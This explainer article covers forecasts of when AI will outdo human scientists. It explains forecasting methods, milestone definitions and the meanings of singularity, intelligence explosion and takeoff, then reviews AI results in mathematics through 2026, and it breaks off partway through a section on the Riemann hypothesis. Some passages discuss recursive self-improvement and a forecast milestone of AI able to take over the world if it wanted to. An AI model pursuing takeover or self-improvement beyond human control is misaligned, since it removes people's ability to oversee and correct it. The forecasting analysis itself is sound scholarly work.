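# When AI Will Outdo Human Scientists: The Forecasts, and How Ideas of Singularity and Takeoff Shape Them

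## What a forecast of AI outdoing scientists states

Artificial intelligence already does part of the work of research, and many people now try to predict when it will do that work better than human scientists. Forecasters call such a prediction a timeline. A proper timeline includes a milestone, which describes what an AI system would have to be able to do, and a set of probabilities for when such a system will arrive. A headline like "AI will overtake scientists by 2030" doesn't specify what the system would have to do or how likely it is to arrive by that date.

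Governments, companies and researchers use these forecasts to decide what to prepare for and how urgently. As of December 2026, careful forecasts of broadly similar milestones range from 2027 to about 2050. Some of that gap comes from different readings of the evidence, but much of it arises before anyone looks at the evidence, because forecasters have different milestones in mind, answer differently worded questions or assume a different pace of progress.

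### Probabilities over dates

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030. The remaining 47% covers all later years and the possibility that the milestone never arrives.

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
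| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
| Later or never | 47% | |

The mode is the single most likely year, here 2027. The median is the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, which here falls during 2030. Both correctly summarise the same beliefs, but the mode is a weak claim, because this forecaster also thinks there is an 80% chance that the milestone won't arrive in 2027. The forecast has no average date, because "never" can't be averaged with dates.

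Real forecasts tend to have this lopsided shape, with a hump in the next few years and a long tail. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord of Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative works through one by Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario AI 2027. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the middle 80% of the probability ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

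Ord thinks no single number can adequately represent such a wide spread. Most listeners would take "four years" to mean "three to five years", but Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of arrival within a year and a 10% chance of a wait longer than 25 years. Ord would rather tell a policymaker that nobody knows, though he grants that the forecast contains more information than that. As a compromise, a commenter in the forum discussion of *Broad Timelines* suggested reporting the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile, much as American universities publish the range of test scores among the students they admit. This format seems about right for written reports, even if it doesn't suit conversation.

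A modeller can run a computer model thousands of times with varied inputs and take the median of the results, or run it once with every input set to its own median. AI Futures Project warns in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that the two dates can differ significantly. The modeller may not believe either date. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland's inputs gave a median of late 2030 for the full automation of coding, but Lifland's own median was mid-2032, mostly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

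Many timelines are also conditional forecasts, which give probabilities that hold if a stated condition is true. The usual condition is that nobody deliberately slows AI development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".

A forecast's condition can matter as much as the evidence. Suppose the figures in the table assume no slowdown, and the forecaster sees a one-in-four chance that governments or companies will slow the work enough to push the milestone past 2030. The chance of arrival by the end of 2030 is then three quarters of 53%, or about 40%, and the median moves to a later year, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likewise writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that a pause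 or an agreed limit on the pace of development makes the timelines longer. If a pause came and 2027 then passed without the milestone, the conditional forecast would be untested, because its condition was not met.

A related mistake is to forecast that something could happen and let the audience think it will. In Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord calls this one of the most common mistakes in the field.

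### Milestones from narrow to broad

"Outdoing scientists" can mean anything from one spectacular result to superiority at everything. The narrowest milestone in use is solving a single famous problem. AI has already solved some, including Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry that it had disproved by July 2026. Ord was impressed, partly because the disproof connected two areas of mathematics that nobody had known to be related. But a forecast about proofs covers only part of a mathematician's work. Ord distinguishes proving a stated claim from choosing which questions are worth pursuing, and both from inventing a new theory, as Claude Shannon did with information theory.

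The next milestone is the automated coder (AC), an AI system good enough that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, imagines a present-day AI company that replaces its human coders with the system and lets it use 5% of the company's computing power. The system qualifies if the work goes as fast as it would with human coders and no AI.

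Writing code is only part of research, even in AI. An AI counts as a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) if a company would rather have it work alone than have a team of the world's best human AI researchers work without AI. Besides coding, a SAR needs what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, which is skill at setting directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Someone who thinks taste is hard to automate can expect an automated coder soon and a SAR much later.

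Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is broader still, because it must be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To pass the AI Futures Project's test, a system given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare must be able to fully automate 95% of the jobs that Americans do remotely. The test requires no physical skill, so a system could pass it and still be unable to run an experiment at a laboratory bench.

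Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to a similar level of capability, but it has no fixed threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organisation RAND, collects several definitions. The definition in OpenAI's charter covers most economically valuable work. A definition common in expert surveys requires AI to perform most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is a much lower bar than beating the top experts. The AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using the term in its forecasts. Ord still uses it, and compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which is easy to see from the valley but has an edge that is hard to find once you reach the mist.

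The highest level is superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at nearly every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project also defines this level numerically, requiring the gap between a superintelligence and the best human to be twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. It measures these gaps in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely a population is spread. If the best human in a field were four standard deviations above the median professional, a superintelligence would have to be twelve above that professional. The question of takeoff is how long it would take to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence.

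This list is not a timetable, because an AI system can be far along on one milestone and have made no progress on another. Ord counts the belief that capabilities arrive together as a common mistake.

Forecasts also differ in what has to happen for a milestone to count. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it, from its use in ordinary products and workflows and from its measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right. Mowshowitz's longer list of things people mean by a timeline includes the moment when AI has taken over AI research, the first large impact on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

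Ord forecasts when AI will be able to take over the world if it wanted to and will have at least doubled the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* objected that people could argue for years over whether AI had reached this milestone, and asked for something measurable. Ord replied that measurable milestones also have problems. If the milestone is AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, the date depends on the hardest jobs needed to reach 99%, which may include some that society reserves for people for legal or personal reasons. The forecaster must also work out how that date relates to the one that matters. A measurable milestone is better for scoring forecasters, but a vaguer one may be closer to what planners need to know.

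### AI research and the rest of science

Automated coders and superhuman AI researchers concern AI R&D, the research and engineering by which people improve AI systems. Sarma and colleagues list science at large separately, as AI that can carry out original research at or above expert level, from forming a hypothesis to designing and running the experiment. One yardstick for this is the Nobel Turing Challenge, whose goal is AI that makes discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. A predicted date for a superhuman AI researcher is therefore not a prediction of when AI will outdo scientists in chemistry or medicine, though the two are often confused.

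Forecasters still watch AI R&D first, for decent reasons. The work is digital, and an AI system can work directly with its materials, which are code, data and computing power. Results also come back faster than they do from a clinical trial or a field season. Quick checks help train AI too. Ord attributes the recent leaps in mathematics and coding to training in which a model attempts a problem repeatedly and learns from the answers that prove correct. Most work has no such loop; to learn to run a café this way, for example, an AI would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

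The most important reason is feedback. Unlike better AI for chemistry, better AI for AI research produces better AI, which may then speed up the next round of research. Progress in other sciences could follow. Sarma and colleagues say the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability is how much AI speeds up AI research.

How much of this has begun is in dispute. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Some observers take the growing use of AI inside AI companies as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Ord adds that coding may not be the bottleneck, since somebody has to spot the important conceptual problems and invent new designs. Computing power is also a limit in the AI Futures Project's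 model, where automating more of the coding matters less and less as the company runs short of computing power for its experiments.

The same model mainly tracks how far AI automates and speeds up AI research, which makes it less useful for predicting when AI will outdo scientists across science as a whole. Its creators describe its milestones for general ability as "calculated very roughly", so its dates for TED-AI deserve less trust than its dates for an automated coder.

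### Who forecasts, and where framing enters

Four groups produce most of the dates. Surveyed experts are mainly AI researchers, who know the technology but have no track record at this kind of prediction. Superforecasters have predicted accurately in forecasting tournaments, though mostly on questions with nearer deadlines. Modellers, such as the AI Futures Project, write equations for how computing power, human labour and AI assistance produce progress, and use them to project future progress. Company leaders see AI systems before the public does, but have a commercial interest in how people regard those systems. They also tend to give dates without probabilities. For example, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* could not determine whether the AI company Anthropic meant a chance above one half.

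Framing affects all of these forecasts through the wording of the question, the definition of the milestone and the assumed model of how fast AI progresses.

The wording of a survey question can change the forecast date even when the milestone is the same. A survey may ask how likely AI is to reach the milestone by 2040, or in which year the chance will reach 50%. People with settled beliefs would give consistent answers to both questions. The AI Futures Project points to a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the choice between these two forms had a huge effect, and takes this as a sign that most experts have not thought much about the subject.

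Definitions also affect a forecast's date, but readers can at least look them up. "As well as a typical human" and "as well as the top experts" describe different machines, and there is no reason to expect both in the same year.

The model of speed is the hardest of the three to see because forecasts often leave it unstated. A milestone that is ten years away at the pace of December 2026 will arrive in December 2036 if that pace holds. If AI assistance makes the pace double every two years, the milestone will arrive in the spring of 2031. If new ideas get harder to find, so that the pace halves every five years, the milestone will never arrive, because all future progress will add up to only about seven years' worth at the starting pace.

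## What singularity, intelligence explosion and takeoff mean

Forecasters who expect AI to speed up its own development predict that later milestones will closely follow earlier ones, while others may spread the same milestones over decades. People usually call the faster scenario a singularity, an intelligence explosion or a takeoff, and often treat these terms as synonyms. But the terms originally referred to different claims, some of which contradict each other.

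### The original statements

The word "singularity" entered this discussion through Ulam's obituary of a fellow mathematician, *John von Neumann* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation between the two friends about ever faster technical progress, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark is one sentence long, with no reference to thinking machines and no date, and it isn't clear which of the two said it. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no value, not even infinity. Both men would have known this, though they may not have meant the term so exactly.

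The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. He described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would be far better than even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Since designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good argued that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

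Good's forecast failed, but people still use his argument. It doesn't prove that progress would speed up. Suppose the first machine needs ten years to find an improvement and its better successor needs twenty, because the easy improvements have gone. Each machine designs a better one, as the argument requires, but progress slows down. Good also starts with a more capable machine than the argument needs. To start the loop, a machine only has to outdo people at AI research, and it could still be hopeless at law or chemistry.

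Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) joined the two ideas. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that technology would soon create intelligence greater than human. It might come from computers, computer networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. He called that event the singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded". He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, basing these dates mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The window, which has four years left, covers only the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Vinge had "only analogies" for what would happen a month or a day later, chiefly the rise of humankind among the animals.

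In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) used "singularity" to mean a period, rather than an event, in which technology changes so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life. He expected that by the end of the 2020s computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, and that the singularity would follow in 2045. Growth stays finite in this account, but it gets so steep that people who haven't merged with their technology would experience a break in history.

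The 2045 date depends on a choice that is easy to miss. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation:

- In the early 2030s, a thousand dollars buys about 10¹⁷ calculations per second. The world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, so each year's new machines add about 10²⁶ calculations per second, which is Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains together.
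- In the mid-2040s, a thousand dollars alone buys 10²⁶ calculations per second. Each year's new machines then add a billion times the capacity of all those brains.

Kurzweil put the singularity in the mid-2040s, when he expected machine computing capacity to reach a billion times humanity's. He argued that merely matching humanity's capacity would not change human life profoundly enough. AI Impacts sees no clear reason for setting the threshold at a billion. If Kurzweil had set it at parity, the same trends would have put the singularity in the early 2030s.

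According to the publisher's description of a later book by Kurzweil, AI will become superintelligent during the 2030s, and the singularity will come by 2045, when people can connect their brains directly to AI. In Vinge's sense, the singularity would already have happened in the 2030s. So two people could expect the same events at the same times and still date the singularity ten years apart, because they define it differently.

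### Three schools of thought

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, complained about this confusion in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He identified three schools of thought about the singularity and gave each a modest core claim and a stronger one.

The accelerating change school, whose best-known member is Kurzweil, argues that because technology helps to produce more technology, the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change next. In its strong form, it claims that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions, including AI, will arrive.

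Vinge's school is called the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole, from behind which no light escapes. Its core claim is that minds smarter than ours would make the future strange in a way that better gadgets never could. In the strong version, the future after that point is completely unpredictable, because anyone who could predict what a superhuman mind will do would have to be as smart as that mind. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves only an equally strong player could foresee. The strong claim goes too far even for chess, because a beginner who can't name Deep Blue's next move can still say with confidence who will win.

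The intelligence explosion is the school of thought associated with Good and Yudkowsky. Human intelligence has produced all our technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that this continues up to superintelligence.

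The core claims support each other, but the strong ones can't all be true. Suppose someone extends the historical trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The event horizon claim implies that nobody can make that prediction, while the intelligence explosion claim implies that chips will improve far faster than predicted, because the new minds will work at the speed of electronics.

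Kurzweil's two dates, 2029 and 2045, raise this problem. He expects machines to redesign themselves in cycles too quick for people to follow, but in the book this lets the old curve continue after human thinking becomes too slow. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion would expect the curve to bend sharply upwards soon after 2029, and would find the further sixteen years hard to explain.

### Explosions with and without new chips

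Current forecasts of AI research mostly rely on the third of Yudkowsky's ideas, the intelligence explosion, in a version that leaves out the ultraintelligent machine. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that packs years of advances into months or less. The paper's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The definition concerns only pace. Two years of progress in two months, twelve times the ordinary pace, would clearly qualify, but a 20% speed-up would not, even if AI did nearly all the work.

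An explosion could come from software, hardware or both. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three cases:

- In a software explosion, AI finds better algorithms, data and training methods, and progress accelerates on the chips that companies already have.
- In an AI-technology explosion, AI has to improve the design of chips as well.
- In a full-stack explosion, AI also has to improve the production of chips, which includes building new factories.

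The main difference is delay. A company can use an improved model for the next round of research almost immediately, though Chan and colleagues note that one large training run can take three months or more. Manufacturing and construction usually delay better hardware by years. Most discussion concerns software because AI will probably automate the software loop first, and that loop can run fastest.

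Software improvements alone may not be enough to cause an intelligence explosion. New ideas might get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, or experiments might need more computing power than anyone has. Modellers of takeoff try to estimate both effects. Even if the software loop stalls, better chips or more factories could still make an explosion possible, though it would come later and more slowly. Someone who says "there will be no intelligence explosion" may therefore mean only that there won't be one before the factories are built.

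### How people measure takeoff speed

The economist Walt Rostow used "takeoff" in 1960 for the shift from stagnation to sustained growth, as Spiegel and a co-author recount in a study of growth accelerations. In AI, the word refers to the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, and people disagree about how long it will last.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known scale of takeoff speeds in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As AI Impacts summarises it, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The scale doesn't clearly cover takeoffs that last weeks. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, describes a "crossover", the point where the AI itself starts to contribute most of what goes into its further improvement. Crossover can happen well after the AI reaches human level, so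 a takeoff might begin slowly and finish fast.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider a similar gap but label its length differently. They call a takeoff fast if it takes months, weeks or days, and slow if it takes years or decades. A three-year takeoff is therefore moderate by Bostrom's definition but slow by theirs. They also allow a different endpoint, when AI does almost all economically productive work, which could come long after the first superintelligent system.

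The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed that doesn't require judging how intelligent a machine is. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff could therefore mean growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown for long, but it would not jump from ordinary growth straight to a doubling in one year. Comparable jumps are rare in history. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and most likely another between 10,000 and 4000 BC.

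World output may be a poor measure of takeoff speed, though. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. The AI part could grow smoothly for many years while too small to show up in the total, and then quickly overtake the rest. The economic figures would then show a sudden jump even though the technology had developed gradually.

One reader's reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI can fully substitute for people, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which raises the total from twice human output to four times. Four years before that year began, AI output was about 1% of human output, so AI alone roughly doubled the total over those four years, and ordinary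 human growth completes the doubling. In this model, takeoff is slow by Christiano's test if AI output grows by less than a factor of three each year, and fast if it grows by more. At a factor of ten, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was only an eighth of human output, and no four-year doubling would have come before it. Whether the objection is right therefore depends on the growth rate.

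Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, uses an earlier starting point. It measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. The measure ignores whether businesses have adopted the AI. The AI Futures Project instead measures the time between its own milestones, such as an automated coder and superintelligence.

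These measures can give different answers about a single course of events. Imagine the following:

- At the start of 2028, AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks.
- At the start of 2031, a company has an automated coder.
- At the start of 2032, AI reaches human level and could do every cognitive task.
- In the middle of 2032, the same company has superintelligence.
- Regulation, construction and habit delay the economic effects. World output doubles between the start of 2034 and the end of 2037, and first doubles within a single year in 2040.

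| Measure | What it compares | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Human level to superintelligence | Six months: moderate |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Near-human level to far beyond human | Six months: fast |
| Davidson | 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them | Four years |
| AI Futures Project | Automated coder to superintelligence | Eighteen months |
| Christiano | Four-year and one-year doublings of output | Slow |

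Now suppose that businesses adopt the new AI at once, so that output doubles during 2033 after years of ordinary growth. Christiano's test then classifies the takeoff as "fast", although the AI itself hasn't changed. The measures of capability are more relevant to forecasting when AI will outdo scientists, though a finance ministry would have good reason to prefer Christiano's test.

### Speed, date and continuity

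Takeoff speed is separate from the date takeoff starts. Suppose one forecaster expects human-level AI in 2045 and superintelligence a month later, while another expects human-level AI in 2028 and superintelligence fifteen years after that. Their dates for superintelligence are only about two years apart, but the forecaster who expects the faster takeoff thinks AI will match a human scientist seventeen years later than the other does.

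In practice the two beliefs affect each other. Mowshowitz expects AI that can take over AI research to lead quickly to AI that can do all white-collar work. Anyone who accepts this can forecast one date and infer the other with little further evidence, whereas someone who expects slow progress needs separate evidence for each milestone.

Continuity, meaning whether AI improves in many small steps or a few large jumps, is separate from speed. A smooth takeoff could take only a month if capability doubled every day or so. A takeoff could also begin with a single jump to human level and then continue slowly for decades. Smooth progress can start soon and end before institutions have time to react, so a prediction of it is not a reason to relax. People may take it as one because they tend to hear "gradual" as "slow".

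### What AI researchers mean by these words

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. They found seven through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through workshops at machine-learning conferences, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier interviewees. Of the 25, seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofit organisations.

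The interviewees had some interest in the subject, and the researchers say the sample wasn't random. They looked for dissent, partly by asking each interviewee to suggest people who might disagree. Still, 86% of those they invited did not take part, so it would be unwise to read the results as percentages of the whole profession.

In the definition the interviewers supplied, an "intelligence explosion" begins with AI that develops more advanced AI, which does the same, faster and better each time, until the process sustains itself without people. The paper describes the result as "exponential growth in AI capabilities" in its list of terms, but as explosive growth "beyond our comprehension" in the notes to the interview questions. These descriptions are not equivalent. Several measures of AI ability were already growing exponentially in 2025, with people still closely involved, whereas growth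 beyond comprehension involves Vinge's horizon.

The interviewers defined AI that automates AI research loosely, to avoid leading people towards one scenario. Their definition covers any system able to "meaningfully contribute" to the development of leading models. Such a system is far weaker than a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), so someone could expect it soon without expecting an SAR soon.

Field and colleagues found that participants used "intelligence explosion", "takeoff", "singularity" and "recursive improvement" in fairly similar ways. This finding seems weak, since the interviewers had given everyone a definition of at least one of the terms. Before asking about an intelligence explosion, they had also asked about the AI 2027 scenario and described it to anyone who hadn't read it. The finding does show that few people objected to the vocabulary. Only two people, a postdoctoral fellow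 and a doctoral student from a neighbouring science, disliked "intelligence explosion". A researcher at a leading company defended "singularity" even though people mock it. The researcher compared it to an event horizon because they couldn't picture the world after something had improved itself so quickly.

Most participants were willing to talk about an explosion as the natural result of automating AI research, without necessarily expecting one. In sixteen interviews, participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth, most often citing limited computing power. Two participants clearly rejected the possibility of AI achieving recursive self-improvement. Another, at a leading company, objected to the "all or nothing" picture in which somebody one day gets self-improvement working, and thought the process was much more gradual.

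Company and academic researchers disagreed more about the path to automated AI research than about what the terms mean. Those at leading companies mostly saw a clear route through steady improvement. Academics' views varied more. Several thought that major obstacles remained, such as AI's difficulty in coming up with ideas that change a field, but one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student.

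Participants had several explanations for the divide. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another, and that their leaders encouraged discussion of self-improvement. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, where a person who raises the subject risks looking like a "crackpot". Another explanation is that people who already believe in rapid progress tend to seek jobs at the companies, which also need investors to believe in it. Twenty-five interviews can't show how much each of these matters, so they don't justify treating the company view as simply better informed or dismissing it as salesmanship. The interviews are also more than a year old, and some participants may have dropped their doubts in 2026.

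### Claims that the singularity has begun

People once used these words to make forecasts, and some now use them to describe the present. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called a June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", and in 2026 some people said that the singularity had begun.

Whether such statements are true depends on what the speaker means. Bostrom dates takeoff from human-level AI, so someone who says it has started in his sense must show that AI has reached that level. Davidson dates it from the point when AI could do a fifth of cognitive work, and it is much easier to argue that the AI of 2026 has reached that point.

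Believers in accelerating change can easily find evidence for it in almost any decade of the past two centuries. The event horizon, the point past which models fail, is harder to test, but short-term forecasts offer a check. If the world has passed that point, careful forecasts of the next year or two should start to fail badly, including those by people with excellent records. As long as such forecasts keep beating guesswork, the horizon is still some way off.

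Identifying an intelligence explosion requires the most specific evidence. AI progress must be speeding up because of AI's own contribution, rather than because of more money, chips or staff. Each speed-up must also help produce the next, so a single boost that levels off doesn't qualify. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the research AI does together with how quickly AI is improving, for instance in how much computing power a model needs to reach a given level.

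AI's share of the work can be a misleading sign of how close an intelligence explosion is. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. But they judge that the productivity gains from automation have not reached the level needed to trigger an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

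Mowshowitz doubts that recursive self-improvement will start at any single moment, but finds it useful to speak of a point when it has "clearly begun in earnest". By then people are less and less involved, and progress is speeding up in a way that should continue through what would once have been many years of advances. This test depends on a prediction, and at first the start of an explosion could look exactly like a temporary spurt. To tell them apart, observers would need several more rounds of improvement, as well as figures that AI companies so far publish only in part.

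## Where AI already outdoes scientists, and where laboratories set the pace

As of December 2026, AI's record in science is very uneven. It has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, but by July 2026 no AI-discovered drug had won approval in the United States. How soon AI will outdo scientists therefore depends heavily on which scientists the forecaster means.

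### From helper to record-breaker in mathematics

In the spring of 2025, AI could help research mathematicians but rarely surprised them. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google system, on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have got any one of these results in a few months.

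Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems with known answers, have risen quickly. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the test's hardest level, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the strongest models from one another.

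A high score on questions with known answers doesn't prove that a model can answer open ones. The results of 2026 do.

| Date in 2026 | Result | Who | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Counterexample to Erdős's unit-distance conjecture | OpenAI | More pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart than Erdős expected |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes problem | OpenAI | The equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds |
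| 6 October | Unique Games Conjecture, with solutions or progress on 371 other problems | OpenAI | For many optimisation problems, slightly beating the standard approximation is as hard as finding the exact answer |
| Early November | Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Physical Superintelligence, using an Anthropic model | On most random inputs, quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer looks at the data |
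| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude | The count of prime numbers stays very close to its predicted value |
| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | A formula much like an easy one has no short method of calculation |
| 2 December | One case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture | Google DeepMind and Carlo Pagano | A predicted statistical pattern in number theory is real |

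Quanta Magazine (2026) considers the May result the first AI proof of historical significance, though human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks. By the start of August, OpenAI had used an early version of Astra to solve ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. The company said each solution cost under $2,000, but Willison (2026) points out that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the model had failed on other major problems and had solved no Millennium Prize problem "yet". About five weeks later, OpenAI's agents solved one of these seven problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000.

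*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that the two November proofs of VP ≠ VNP came out within hours of each other. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of turning an n-by-n grid of numbers into a single number. The determinant is easy to calculate. The permanent looks almost identical, but Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of n. A fixed power nᵏ equals exp(k log n). Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some constant c, and OpenAI's proof gives a weaker bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Because both exponents are above 1, both bounds eventually exceed every fixed power of n. They are still far below the roughly 2ⁿ operations that the best known method uses.

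Mathematicians have long seen this conjecture as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, the claim that some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check. P ≠ NP was still open in early December.

### Navier–Stokes: ten thousand agents and a human strategy

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. They treat a fluid as continuous, not as a collection of molecules. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether the equations allowed a blowup, in which a fluid that starts out moving smoothly reaches infinite speed in a finite time.

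OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how the company found a solution. On 1 September its staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems, so they set groups of AI agents, running on an unreleased model, to work on all the open ones. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Staff gave the groups different official versions of the Navier–Stokes problem. Some groups tried to prove that fluid flows stay smooth, while others tried to find a blowup, where smoothness breaks down.

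They also set the agents some easier problems. In one, nearly 100 agents found a blowup in the Euler equations for a frictionless fluid in about 50 hours. The staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target and moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems. They showed these agents the Euler solution, switched them to a better-trained version of the model partway through, and used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to pass the best ideas between groups.

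The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Its solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out long and thin. The core shrinks as it speeds up, so the total energy stays finite. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars.

The central strategy came from people. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to Luis Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation and later work with Diego Córdoba. They built a blowup from an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution with a smooth outside force, but the combined force was too rough to meet the terms of the prize. The AI agents found a way to keep it smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

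Credit is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced closely related results twelve hours before OpenAI did, and had used OpenAI's models among others. In his statement, Buckmaster appears to suggest that OpenAI benefited from their work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work, but can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

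To check the proof, GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every logical step. People then only have to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the original problem. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result, a blowup that needs no outside force.

### The Riemann hypothesis: certain, with no paper

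Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 is that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some trivial ones. If so, the number of primes below any given number is always close to a known estimate.

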